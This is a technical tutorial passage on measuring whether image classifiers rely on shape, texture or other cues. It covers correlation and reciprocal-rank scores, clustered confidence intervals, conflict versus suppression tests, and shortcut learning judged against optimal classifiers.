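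MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP counts the items where the model's answer and the linguistic label are both "yes", and TN counts those where both are "no". FP counts the items where only the model's answer is "yes", and FN counts those where only the linguistic label is "yes". A model that always follows the linguistic cue scores 1, and one that always follows the surface cue scores −1.

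If "yes" and "no" are equally common in both the labels and the model's answers, the formula reduces to 2c − 1, where c is the cue-choice rate for the linguistic cue. Warstadt and colleagues set a pass mark of 0.7 for their single-cue controls, which therefore corresponds to 85% correct.

The correlation and the cue-choice rate diverge when a model favours one answer. Suppose a model answers "no" to only 50 of 1,000 items, and the linguistic cue supports "no" on all 50. The model follows the linguistic cue on 55% of the items, which would normally mean a correlation of 0.10, but the actual correlation is 0.23. It is higher because the model's rare "no" answers always match the cue. The correlation is therefore useful for detecting whether the cue has any influence, but it overstates how often the cue determines the answer.

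A correlation near 0 is ambiguous in the same way as an accuracy of 50%. An average over many tasks can also be near 0 because half the results are close to 1 and half are close to −1, so Warstadt and colleagues show the whole distribution of scores.

### Credit for coming second

All the scores so far use only the model's top answer. Kim and colleagues instead use the rank r of the correct label among all 1,000, and average its reciprocal over N images:

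mean reciprocal rank = (1 / N) × Σ 1/r

A label earns the reciprocal of its rank, so first place earns 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. This score is calculated once for shape and once for texture, and shape preference is the shape score divided by the sum of the two. Each image used for these scores shows only one cue, so this preference does not come from conflict items.

The same formula can be useful on conflict items, because it shows whether the model detected the losing cue. Suppose both labels rank hundredth on model A's 200 "other" images. If the losing label always comes second on the remaining 800, the model scores 0.48 for shape and 0.72 for texture, which gives a shape preference of 0.40. If the top answers stay the same but the losing label always comes hundredth, the scores are 0.17 and 0.64, and the preference is 0.21.

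Very different rankings can give a similar mean reciprocal rank. A label that always comes second scores 0.5, and a label that comes first on half the images and close to last on the rest scores about the same. Reporting how often the label comes first, alongside the mean reciprocal rank, separates these cases.

### How certain is a shape bias of 0.20?

For a shape bias p based on n answers that match either cue, the usual approximate 95% interval is

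p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Model A gave 800 usable answers, so its interval is 0.20 ± 0.03. Model B gave only 80, so its interval is 0.20 ± 0.09, and even that is slightly too narrow for so few answers. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that, in simulations with 100 test items, 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which for model B runs from 0.13 to 0.30.

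A more serious problem is that the formula treats the answers as independent. A trained network always gives the same answer to the same image, so the uncertainty is about how it would classify other images made in the same way from other photographs. Suppose the 1,000 images come from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, as in the original shape and texture test. The answers to images that share a photograph then tend to be correlated.

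Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that whether to allow for such groups should depend on how the researchers drew their sample or designed their experiment. Here the tester picked a few photographs of each kind from the many available, so the analysis should allow for grouping by both object and texture.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for grouped test items. When all groups have the same size m, it multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by

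1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between answers in the same group. Model A has about 17 usable answers per texture photograph. If ρ is 0.2, the variance is 4.1 times as large, and the interval widens from ±0.03 to ±0.06. If every texture photograph always produced the same kind of answer, model A would in effect have 48 observations instead of 800, and the interval would be ±0.11. These correlations are invented, but the effect can be this large in practice. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

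The correction could matter for Model B even though it averages fewer than two usable answers per texture, because its 80 answers could easily come from the few textures it recognises. If they came from eight textures, the same ρ would widen the interval from ±0.09 to ±0.15.

Resampling handles both kinds of photograph without the need to guess ρ:

1. Draw 48 texture photographs at random from the 48, putting each one back before the next draw. Some will come up several times and others not at all.
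2. Count each conflict image as many times as its texture photograph came up, and recalculate the shape bias. Repeat this a few thousand times and note the variance of the results.
3. Do the same with the 160 object photographs, and then with the 1,000 images individually.
4. Add the variances for textures and objects, and subtract the variance for individual images, which would otherwise count twice. The square root is the standard error.

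With only three textures per category, the grouped standard error is probably still too small. Bowyer and colleagues found that grouped standard errors give intervals that are too narrow when there is little data. Adding new texture photographs would help more than making more images from the same 48.

A tester comparing two models should use the same draws for both and look at the difference in their scores. Miller explains that models tend to get the same items wrong, and that pairing their answers removes this shared variation. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* does something similar with a logistic regression that includes a separate term for every image. The odds of naming the shape were about 2.8 times as high for AlexNets as for ResNet-50s, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 3.5. The interval may be too narrow because it doesn't account for images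 made from the same photograph.

### Training runs are a sample too

When a claim is about a training method rather than one trained network, the confidence interval also has to cover the variation between training runs. Ten networks tested on the same 1,000 images give 10,000 answers, but those answers aren't independent. The tester can calculate one score per network, repeatedly resample whole networks with replacement, and measure the variance of the average score across the resamples. Adding this to the variance from the photographs gives a reasonable estimate of the total variance.

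Three runs are too few for resampling to work well. Si and colleagues tested three random sets of examples per prompt, and their error bars show the standard deviation of the three results. The standard deviation measures how much the results vary, rather than how precisely the experiment estimates their average. A conventional 95% interval for the average of three results extends about 2.5 standard deviations either way.

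Random starts don't account for all the variation between networks of the same name. AlexNet had a shape bias of 42.9% in the original test. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that the team behind that test later measured 25.3% for a version built with different software and trained on randomly cropped photographs. VGG-16 fell from 17.2% to 9.2%. AlexNet's 18-point drop is larger than the 12-point gap between AlexNet and GoogLeNet in the original test, so comparing designs is only convincing if the networks had the same training.

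### Sixteen answers or a thousand

Models A and B could give any ImageNet label, but the original test limited both people and networks to 16 categories. Researchers usually apply this limit to a network by adding the probabilities of the labels in each category and taking the category with the highest total.

Kim and colleagues object that this can turn a wrong answer into a right one. If a network's top three labels are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", and "rabbit" is not on the list, the tester records "cat". They report that restricting the labels raised CNNs' average accuracy on the original conflict images from 4% to 20% for shape, and from 21% to 30% for texture.

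The restriction affects weak models most. If the "other" answers of models A and B carried no information and were spread evenly over the 16 categories, model A would gain about 12 answers for each cue, and its shape bias would rise only from 0.20 to 0.21. Model B would gain about 57 for each cue, and its shape bias would rise to 0.38 with no improvement in recognition.

Restricting the labels also moved the shape bias of real networks towards 0.50, including all 14 CNNs of different designs that Kim and colleagues list. ResNet-50 went from 0.19 to 0.22, and InceptionV3 went from 0.56 to 0.50, which removed its slight preference for shape. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 90% with the full list of labels and 74% with the restricted one.

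However, these results don't fit the reported averages, so the size of the effect is less clear than its direction. Accuracies of 20% and 30% suggest a typical shape bias of about 0.40, but only one of the 14 CNNs scored above 0.30 with restricted labels.

There are also good reasons to restrict networks to the listed categories. In the original experiment, a person who saw a rabbit had to choose something else, because "rabbit" wasn't listed. If only the networks can answer "rabbit", a difference between people and networks may come from the answer format. Also, a network that ranks "elephant" just behind an unlisted animal has probably used the skin texture, but scoring only its top answer from the full label list would miss this.

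Gavrikov and colleagues tested both formats on models that accept images and text. When the models chose from a list of categories, their average shape bias was 61.6%, and 78.9% of answers matched either cue. When they wrote a short description instead, the figures were 63.9% and 71.0%. The share of matches fell because some descriptions were too general to name any category. The average shape biases are close, but individual models differed more, and one model's shape bias was only 38.2% for descriptions. A program assigned each description to the category with the closest meaning, so this format wasn't completely free either.

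Another option is to let both people and networks decline to answer. In their suppression experiments, Burgert and colleagues gave people a "not clear" button. To match it, they counted a network's answer as correct only if its category had a probability above 0.5. The threshold was arbitrary, but taking the most probable category instead gave nearly the same pattern of results. For a conflict test, it is safest to report the counts under both the full and the restricted list, and to use the restricted counts for comparisons with people.

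### Different rules with the same average

Even a precise score may fit several rules, as the calculations for cues with three values showed. With three cues of two values each, a majority vote has an unbiased accuracy of 3/4 for each cue, because the other two cues outvote it in two of the eight combinations. A model that picks one cue at random for each item picks a given cue a third of the time and agrees with it by chance in half of the remaining cases, so its unbiased accuracy for each cue is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

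So far the averages differ. But a model that takes a majority vote on two thirds of the items and guesses on the rest also scores 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 for every cue. A table of the individual combinations separates it from the model that picks a cue at random:

| Rule | All cues agree: gives their answer | One against two: sides with the lone cue | Unbiased accuracy for each cue |
|---|---|---|---|
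| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 3/4 |
| One cue at random | 100% | 33% | 2/3 |
| Majority vote on two thirds, guess on the rest | 83% | 17% | 2/3 |

A regression gives the same information in a form that is easier to extend to more cues. Code each cue x and the answer as +1 for class 1 and −1 for class 2, and fit

answer = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + b₁₂₃x₁x₂x₃

If the model treats the two classes alike, the three single-cue terms and the product term are sufficient. On a full crossing, each single-cue weight equals twice that cue's unbiased accuracy minus one, so these weights add no information beyond the accuracies. The product term distinguishes the rules. Its weight is −1/2 for the majority vote, 0 for picking a cue at random, and −1/3 for the mixture of voting and guessing. A tester who fits only the three single-cue weights could not tell the last two rules apart, because both give 1/3 for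 each cue.

Logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of an answer, is often a better choice for real networks because many of them add up evidence in roughly this way. Li and colleagues' UrbanCars results give weights of about 1.5 for the car, 1.2 for the background and 1.1 for the object, with a product term of only −0.15. Without the product term, these weights still predict each of the four rates they were calculated from to within about three percentage points. A network that picked a cue at random, but was equally accurate when all three agreed, would have a product term of about +0.4. The network therefore seems to combine all three cues on each image.

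Neither method can show what makes a network switch between cues. A trained network gives the same answer to the same image every time, so a choice that looks random must depend on something the tester has not recorded. For example, in Baker, Lu and colleagues' tests with filled silhouettes, the preferred cue depended on whether the object was an animal or man-made. Splitting the table by category, or adding category to the regression, would reveal such a pattern if each category has enough images.

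## Conflict tests and suppression tests: which cue wins, and which cue the model needs

The invented network from the first section adds up points for colour and size. It classifies by colour whenever the two cues conflict, but it is just as accurate without colour.

The reverse can also happen, where the network needs size even though size never wins a conflict. Suppose 90% of the ordinary images are in greyscale. Conflict items have to show both cues, so they are all in colour, and colour still wins every time. But if a tester makes all the objects the same medium size, the network's score for each greyscale image is zero and it has to guess. It gets the 10% of images in colour right and half of the rest, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 55%.

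A conflict test measures which cue dominates, while a *suppression test* measures how much the model relies on a given cue. The tester removes or weakens that cue, leaves the others, and records how much accuracy falls. Suppression tests can also mislead. If every image is in colour, the network scores 100% with only colour removed and 100% with only size removed, so testing one cue at a time would suggest that it needs neither, even though it scores 50% with both removed.

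### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues built a suppression test for shape, texture and colour, with two transformations for each.

| Cue | Main transformation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Cut the image into a grid and shuffle the pieces | Rotate each piece in place |
| Texture | Bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but mostly spares strong edges | Gaussian blur, which smooths everything |
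| Colour | Convert to greyscale | Shuffle the red, green and blue channels |

They call the effect of a three-by-three grid "global shape suppression" and that of a six-by-six grid "local shape suppression". Their images are 224 pixels wide, so the pieces are about 75 and 37 pixels wide.

To check that each transformation affects mainly its own cue, they took four measurements on 800 photographs. Two measure texture: how much brightness varies within small windows and how much of the image consists of fine detail. The other two measure shape by comparing the edges before and after the transformation. A score of 1 means no change from the original.

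| Transformation | Texture left | Shape left |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Box blur (a plain local average) | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Shuffling, six-by-six | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Rotating, six-by-six | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The bilateral filter offered the best compromise among the five filters compared. Shuffling and rotating received perfect texture scores, but the formula caps every score at 1, so the scores don't reflect any increase in fine detail. Cutting up an image causes such an increase by creating sharp seams.

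The result of the test is the *relative accuracy*, which is accuracy on the suppressed images divided by accuracy on the originals. To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, Burgert and colleagues also correct for guessing:

relative accuracy = (A_suppressed − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

Suppose a two-class network's accuracy falls from 95% to 50%. The simple ratio is 53%, which suggests that half of its ability survived. The ratio corrected for chance is 0, because 50% is chance accuracy for two classes.

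### What people and networks could do without

The comparison with people used 50 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories. Each of the 20 participants saw only one version of each photograph, for a fifth of a second. The table gives simple ratios.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
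| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet (a CNN) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP (a vision transformer trained on images with captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 classified images fairly well without texture but very badly when they were cut into small pieces and shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such CNNs rely mainly on local shape. The modern version has the same design but was trained for longer on more heavily altered images. It kept 62% of its accuracy on the shuffled images, compared with 28% for the standard version, so the design alone can't explain the weakness. Some of the gain may come from training on similarly damaged images, since the modern training blanks out rectangles and pastes parts of one photograph onto another. Burgert and colleagues list this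 kind of overlap between training and test alterations as a limitation.

The photographs were also unusually easy, because the team chose mostly those that a ResNet-50 classified with the greatest confidence. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, average relative accuracy was 62% when smoothing suppressed texture and 24% when shuffling suppressed local shape. The 38% loss from smoothing was nearly twice that on the selected photographs, perhaps partly because the full list requires fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog. Shuffling still reduced accuracy more than smoothing did in 88% of the classes. It had unusually little effect on classes such as corn, zebra, guacamole and stone wall, where a small piece looks much like the whole.

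Suppression tests don't need a second category to supply a rival cue, so they work on images for which a conflict would be hard to build. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five datasets from each of three fields. On everyday photographs, shuffling reduced performance the most. On medical images, removing colour caused a large drop in performance on most datasets, though not on chest X-rays, which have no colour. On remote sensing images, which show the ground from above, smoothing away texture reduced performance much more than it did on photographs, and removing colour also reduced it. Texture may matter more in these images because fields and residential areas have characteristic patterns but no characteristic outline.

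Pretraining also affects these profiles. The remote sensing networks were trained from scratch. When the team started them from ImageNet weights instead, removing texture or colour did up to 20% less damage in some cases, while removing shape did slightly more. Comparisons between fields should therefore use networks that were initialised the same way.

The team also suppressed two cues at once, because cues can stand in for each other. Networks for everyday photographs did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

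### Residues, side effects and seams

Kayyam objects to suppression tests because a network may still be using whatever texture remains. The bilateral filter leaves half of the texture, so testing with it can't show how a network would perform with none. By the team's own measurements, the filter also removes about a fifth of the shape, so part of the accuracy lost to "texture suppression" may come from damaged contours. The test would understate a network's reliance on texture because of the leftover texture and overstate it because of the damaged contours, and nobody knows how large either error is.

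Shuffled images also look nothing like ordinary photographs. To find out how much the seams between the shuffled pieces matter, Burgert and colleagues copied them onto the intact photograph, adding a visible grid without moving anything.

| Network and grid | Relative accuracy with grid lines only | Relative accuracy with shuffled pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50, four-by-four | 81% | 55% |
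| Standard ResNet-50, eight-by-eight | 54% | 7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN), eight-by-eight | 91% | 35% |

The team rightly concludes that the lines can't account for the whole effect, but in the standard ResNet-50, the lines alone caused between two fifths and half of the loss. If the share is similar for the six-by-six grid, about 40 of the 72 points lost there would remain after subtracting the lines' share. That is still twice the loss from smoothing, although the two kinds of damage may not simply add up. Tests that grade attribution maps by deleting the highlighted pixels have the same problem, because deletion also makes the image unfamiliar.

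### Local shape or texture?

The two camps define shape and texture differently. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and they count the form of a part, such as an ear or a wheel, as shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* counts a picture of many bottles as a texture, so a network that recognises the small bottles is using texture by that paper's definition but local shape by Burgert and colleagues'.

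Shuffling can't settle which description fits. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, report that a BagNet restricted to patches of 33 by 33 pixels had the right label among its top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. Such a network might seem safe from shuffling, but a 33-pixel window fits inside a 37-pixel piece in very few positions. The share of windows that no seam crosses is about

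((37.3 − 33 + 1) / 37.3)² ≈ 2%

The same calculation gives 33% for the three-by-three grid. So a network that only collects local patterns of this size would do much worse on the six-by-six grid than on the three-by-three grid, as the standard ResNet-50 did.

These results may be compatible if the standard ResNet-50 depends mainly on patterns a few dozen pixels wide. Smoothing leaves many of these patterns intact, six-by-six shuffling breaks nearly all of them, and style transfer copies them along with the texture. The network would then appear to rely on "texture" in a conflict test and "local shape" in a suppression test while using the same patterns in both. This is only an inference from the sizes involved. A direct test would remove patterns one size at a time, without cutting the image into pieces.

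### Suppression with equal damage

A network that loses more accuracy to shuffling than to smoothing may rely more on shape, or shuffling may have destroyed more information. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual checks can't be used to distinguish these explanations. Moving a photograph five pixels sideways sharply lowered the shape measurements, although the object was as easy to recognise as before. The measurements reflect whether edges have moved or changed, but not how much harder it has become to tell the categories apart.

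Their alternative, the Semantic Degradation Index, estimates that loss directly:

1. A program without a neural network describes each of 800 clean photographs by the amount of detail at different scales in 21 regions of the image.
2. A statistical method finds the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories.
3. For the clean photographs, the program calculates J, the spread between the categories' averages divided by the spread within categories.
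4. It describes the suppressed photographs in the same way, calculates J again, and compares the two:

SDI = 1 − J_suppressed / J_clean

For example, if J falls from 4 to 1, the index is 0.75. Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with many strengths of Gaussian blur, and shape with many strengths of grid distortion, which bends the image without cutting it. They compared accuracy at similar values of the index. All five CNNs, including a ResNet-50, lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. This suggests that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

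The new study also changed both main transformations, replacing shuffling with distortion and the bilateral filter with blur, so the calibration may not be what reversed the result. At one representative strength of each, before any matching, the five CNNs kept an average of 68% of their accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion, and four of the five did worse under blur. The new transformations may therefore explain much of the reversal. Blur is also less selective than the bilateral filter. It damages contours as well as texture, so poor results under blur are weak evidence of reliance on texture alone.

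One weakness of the index is that the statistical method uses up to 512 components to find differences between categories in the same 800 photographs that supply J_clean, so some of the differences it finds will be accidents of those photographs. Almost any change to the images could weaken these accidental differences, and blur and distortion might not weaken them equally. Jiang and colleagues found broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation, and they limit their conclusion to the transformations, networks, images and features they tested.

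Even a perfect calibration slightly changes what a suppression test measures. If shape carries more information about the category than texture does in ordinary photographs, removing all of it should lower accuracy more, and that is part of what it means to need shape. Calibration deliberately removes this difference by matching the damage to the two cues. The uncalibrated drop is therefore the one that shows how much accuracy a network would lose without texture, while comparing the network's sensitivity to two cues requires the calibrated drop.

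### Both tests on the same small shapes

Kayyam's images of striped squares and dotted circles, from a 2026 position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, allow both kinds of test on the same networks. Kayyam trained each type of network ten times on 5,000 images, and every type solved the ordinary task. In the CNNs, texture beat shape both when the textures were swapped and when only one cue was left. Kayyam argues in the paper's published abstract, *Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, that earlier evidence for shape often reflects sensitivity to local contours rather than recognition of overall form.

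The agreement between the tests is weaker support than it seems. When there are only two cues, suppressing texture produces the same images as a single-cue control for shape. If the shapes were too small to tell apart, that alone would produce both results. The texture-only images also had an advantage over the shape-only images. Texture filled the whole picture to avoid revealing an outline, which gave the networks much more texture than they had seen in training.

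Texture-only images also gave better results than shape-only images in a vision transformer and in a plain network without convolutions, so the CNN architecture, which Kayyam blames for the preference, can't be the whole explanation. A CNN that Kayyam modified to keep fewer of its internal responses active relied more on shape after the same training, which is some evidence that design matters, but the improvement did not carry over to textured digits or clothing.

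*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, by contrast, reports that CNNs trained on conflict images labeled by either shape or texture learned shape as easily as texture. It therefore attributes the bias to training on ImageNet. The experiment shows that CNNs can learn shape when the labels require it, but they may still prefer texture when either cue would be enough, which is the situation Kayyam created.

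Training from scratch on an ambiguous set can show that a preference for texture doesn't require ImageNet, but not that the same preference explains what ImageNet networks do. ImageNet photographs, at the usual size, have 64 times as many pixels as Kayyam's images. They cover 1,000 categories instead of two, and nobody arranged for shape and texture to predict the label equally well. A closer comparison would be to train the same ResNet-50 on ambiguous sets made from full-size photographs, after using single-cue training to make shape and texture about equally easy to learn. If texture still won, the architectural explanation would be much more convincing for ImageNet networks.

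### When the tests disagree

Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, ran both tests on nine versions of ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. They trained some versions to imitate a network trained on data from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness and so picks up edges well. These versions had shape biases of 0.38 and 0.49, compared with 0.21 for the standard version, and their accuracy fell more steeply when the image pieces were shuffled. Both results indicate that these versions relied more on shape.

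The tests gave conflicting results for a version trained on both ordinary and stylised photographs. Its shape bias was 0.43, twice that of the standard version, but shuffling reduced its accuracy no more than it reduced the standard version's. It also classified 26% of edge drawings correctly, compared with 11% for the standard version. The network may have learned to use contours while keeping its local patterns as a fallback, which would explain all three results.

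The adversarially trained network had the highest shape bias of the nine, 0.57, but classified only 4% of edge drawings correctly. It probably follows shape when the cues conflict because it has become worse at using texture, rather than better at using shape. Kihara and colleagues treat the two tests as complementary and describe their conflict results as a shift in preference, not as proof that a network relies less on texture.

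*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests networks without conflict or suppression. The researchers used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network gets credit only if it recognises both, so it can't succeed from the pieces alone. With nine categories, a network that guesses gets about 1 pair in 81 right. A BagNet scored close to that, which suggests that clues at the seams between pieces don't reveal the answer.

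Across 86 networks, the anagram score had a correlation of 0.64 with shape bias. Training on stylised images, adversarial training and keeping only the strongest responses in each layer all raised shape bias considerably but improved the anagram score little or not at all. Two vision transformers with similar ImageNet accuracy, about 75%, recognised 24% and 78% of the pairs, and the better one had learned to match images with text. Since neither a high shape bias nor high accuracy guarantees that a network can use the arrangement of an object's parts, testers interested in that ability should measure it directly.

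The choice between conflict and suppression depends on what may happen to the cue. Take the pneumonia detector that used metal tokens to recognise the hospital. If a new hospital's scans have no tokens, its doctors need to know how accurate the detector is with the tokens removed. If the new hospital uses the same token as one where pneumonia was common, but has few cases itself, the token will point to the wrong answer, and only a conflict test shows how often the detector will follow it. A study of what networks prefer to learn also needs conflict items, together with an ambiguous training set. With two results for the same cue, there are four possibilities:

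| Wins conflicts? | Accuracy falls when the cue is removed? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model follows the cue and has no adequate substitute |
| Yes | No | The cue takes priority, but other cues are sufficient |
| No | Yes | Other cues can outweigh it, but some ordinary inputs can't be classified without it |
| No | No | The model ignores the cue or uses it only as a backup |

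Removing the cue together with its main rival helps separate the two explanations in the last row. If accuracy falls further than when only the rival is missing, the cue was a backup. Before accepting any of these explanations, the tester should check that both tests manipulated the same thing. Tests of shape and texture often don't, because a pattern 30 pixels wide can count as texture in the conflict images and as shape in the shuffled ones. Repeating the suppression with a second transformation and at several strengths is also worthwhile, because a ranking that changes with the choice of filter reflects the filter more than the network.

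## Judging a preference against what the training data supported

Suppose a two-class classifier can detect both colour and shape, and follows colour on 90% of conflict items. Whether this is a bias depends on the training data. If colour matched the label on 99% of the training images and shape on 80%, and the two cues failed independently, then they disagreed on about 21% of the images, and colour was right in 96% of those disagreements. Following colour therefore gives the most probable answer, and the score reflects the data, not a preference of the learner. If the two cues' accuracies were swapped, the same score would be a serious fault.

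A cue's *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data. Its *availability* is how easily a model can extract it from the input. In an ambiguous training set, the cues are equally predictive, so any preference between them must come from something other than predictivity. With most other training sets, the tester first has to work out how much reliance on each cue the data justified.

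### Two cues of known strength

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues built datasets in which this amount is known exactly. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, z_s and z_c. The "shortcut" cue z_s is more available, and the "core" cue z_c is usually more predictive.

1. Each number comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on μ for one class and −μ for the other. The sign of the number is the cue's guess at the label.
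2. The distance μ sets the predictivity. A μ of 1.28 makes the sign match the label 90% of the time, a μ of 1.04 makes it match 85% of the time, and a μ of 0 leaves it at chance.
3. Within each class, the two numbers have a correlation σ, usually 0.6.
4. The program spreads each number over 100 input values and multiplies it by an *amplification* factor. It can also pass a cue through several random layers, called *nesting*, which the network must undo to recover the cue. More amplification makes a cue more available, and more nesting makes it less so.

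After training, the researchers test the network on a grid of 30 values of z_s by 30 values of z_c. In 450 of these 900 probes the two signs differ, so half the grid consists of conflict items. The score is

reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷ sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z_c)| )

where n is the number of probes and ŷ is the network's answer, coded as 1 or 0. If the network gets every probe without a conflict right, this reduces to something familiar: the cue-choice rate for the shortcut minus the cue-choice rate for the core cue. The *bias* is the network's reliance minus the reliance of the optimal classifier for the same data.

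Take a shortcut with a predictivity of 85% and a core cue with 90%. Up to a common factor, the optimal weights are

shortcut: μ_s − σμ_c = 1.04 − 0.6 × 1.28 = 0.27

core: μ_c − σμ_s = 1.28 − 0.6 × 1.04 = 0.66

If z_s is 1 and z_c is −1, the total is −0.39 and the optimal classifier follows the core cue. If z_s is 3 and z_c is still −1, the total is 0.15 and it follows the shortcut, because a strong signal from the less predictive cue outweighs a weak one from the more predictive cue. Over the whole grid, it follows the shortcut on 70 conflict probes and the core cue on 380. The other three classifiers in this table are invented.

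| Classifier | Follows shortcut | Follows core cue | Reliance | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 70 | 380 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Network A | 190 | 260 | −0.16 | 0.53 |
| Network B | 225 | 225 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Network C | 300 | 150 | 0.33 | 1.02 |

Network B looks perfectly even-handed on a conflict test, yet it relies on the shortcut far more than the data justify. Network A has the same bias as an example network that Hermann and colleagues display, and here the core cue still wins most of its conflicts. A positive bias therefore doesn't mean that the shortcut is dominant. (The paper gives the range of the bias as −1 to 1, but it can go higher, as network C shows.)

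What a model should do when the cues disagree depends as much on the correlation between the cues as on their predictivities, so match rates of 85% and 90% are not enough to determine it. If σ were 0, the optimal classifier would follow the shortcut on about a third of the conflict probes. If σ were 0.81, the shortcut would add nothing to the core cue, and its correct weight would be zero.

### What made networks rely on the wrong cue

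Hermann and colleagues trained plain networks on 3,200 examples at a time and averaged the results over ten runs. When both cues had a predictivity of 90%, the networks favoured the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured that cue even when it was less predictive than the other.

The bias also depended on the network's design. With an 85% shortcut amplified 64 times as much as the core cue, deeper networks were more biased. Linear networks stayed close to the optimal classifier, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias. Networks also preferred a lightly nested cue to a deeply nested one.

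In images, increasing a cue's area had a similar effect to amplifying it. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two cues. The network over-relied on the circle more as the circle grew. When the circle had four times the area of the square, the network over-relied on it even if it was the less predictive of the two. This fits Burgert and colleagues' objection to the texture-filled backgrounds of style-transfer images.

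The same team then used photographs of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. The bird matched the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on conflict images fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier, and the researchers concluded that the background was more available than the bird. On its own, this conclusion does little more than name whatever predictivity leaves unexplained. The better evidence is that networks followed the bird more often when the researchers enlarged it, cut away patches of background or removed the background's colour.

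One weakness of the comparison with an optimal classifier is that the classifier receives the true value of both cues, whereas a network has to read them from the input. If a network misreads the sign of a 90% cue one time in ten, its reading of the cue matches the label only 82% of the time, and an 85% shortcut is the better guide. A fairer baseline would replace each cue's predictivity with the accuracy that the same kind of network reaches when trained on that cue alone.

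### A theorem and its assumptions

Hermann and colleagues also offer a proof for very wide networks, which learn almost as if they were doing kernel regression, a method that predicts from the similarity between a new input and each training example. In a two-layer linear network, amplifying one cue does not make the network more sensitive to it than to the other. A two-layer network of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product of amplification and μ. In the ReLU network, an 85% cue overtakes a 90% cue once its amplification is about 1.24 times as large, and a 60% cue needs about five times the amplification of the 90% cue.

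The proof assumes a very wide two-layer network and replaces the ReLU formula with a simpler curve. It also assumes that the examples of each class lie very close together, so both cues predict the label almost perfectly, unlike in the experiments. The difference between the cues first appears in a ninth derivative, so the theorem shows the direction of the bias but little about its size. The paper's claim that the bias is inevitable in nonlinear networks is broader than this proof can support.

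Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, consider it risky to assume tight classes, because real examples are widely scattered. They found that linear networks, too, lean towards a shortcut that most examples share, provided the examples are scattered. The two results are compatible because Lim and colleagues varied how common the shortcut was, which is close to varying its predictivity, and the lean they derive is a property of the best-fitting linear rule. Much of that lean would count as correct if measured against an optimal linear classifier.

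They also propose a way to measure availability in real datasets, based on how closely a cue lines up with the patterns the network learns fastest. In photographs of birds and of celebrities, shortcut labels scored higher than the true labels. But the researchers chose those shortcut labels by looking at the network's predictions. According to their theory, how fast a network learns a pattern also depends on how many examples share it, so the measure does not separate availability from the make-up of the training data.

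### Why some cues are easier

Amplification and nesting describe constructed cues. For colour or texture, researchers have looked for a property that predicts which cue a classifier will prefer.

One candidate is how easily a simple probe can recover the cue before any training. Hermann and Lampinen found that colour was the easiest to recover from untrained networks, followed by shape and then texture. Training on images in which two of these cues always went together preserved that order. A separate experiment tested behaviour using strings of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each string carried an easy cue that a single layer can extract, and the other half carried a hard cue that requires combining several digits. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, and the network used it when the easy cue was nearly useless. Once the easy cue matched the label 80% of the time, the network relied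 more on the easy cue. If the two cues fail independently, the hard one is right in 69% of disagreements, so the network relied on the less reliable cue even though it was able to learn the better one.

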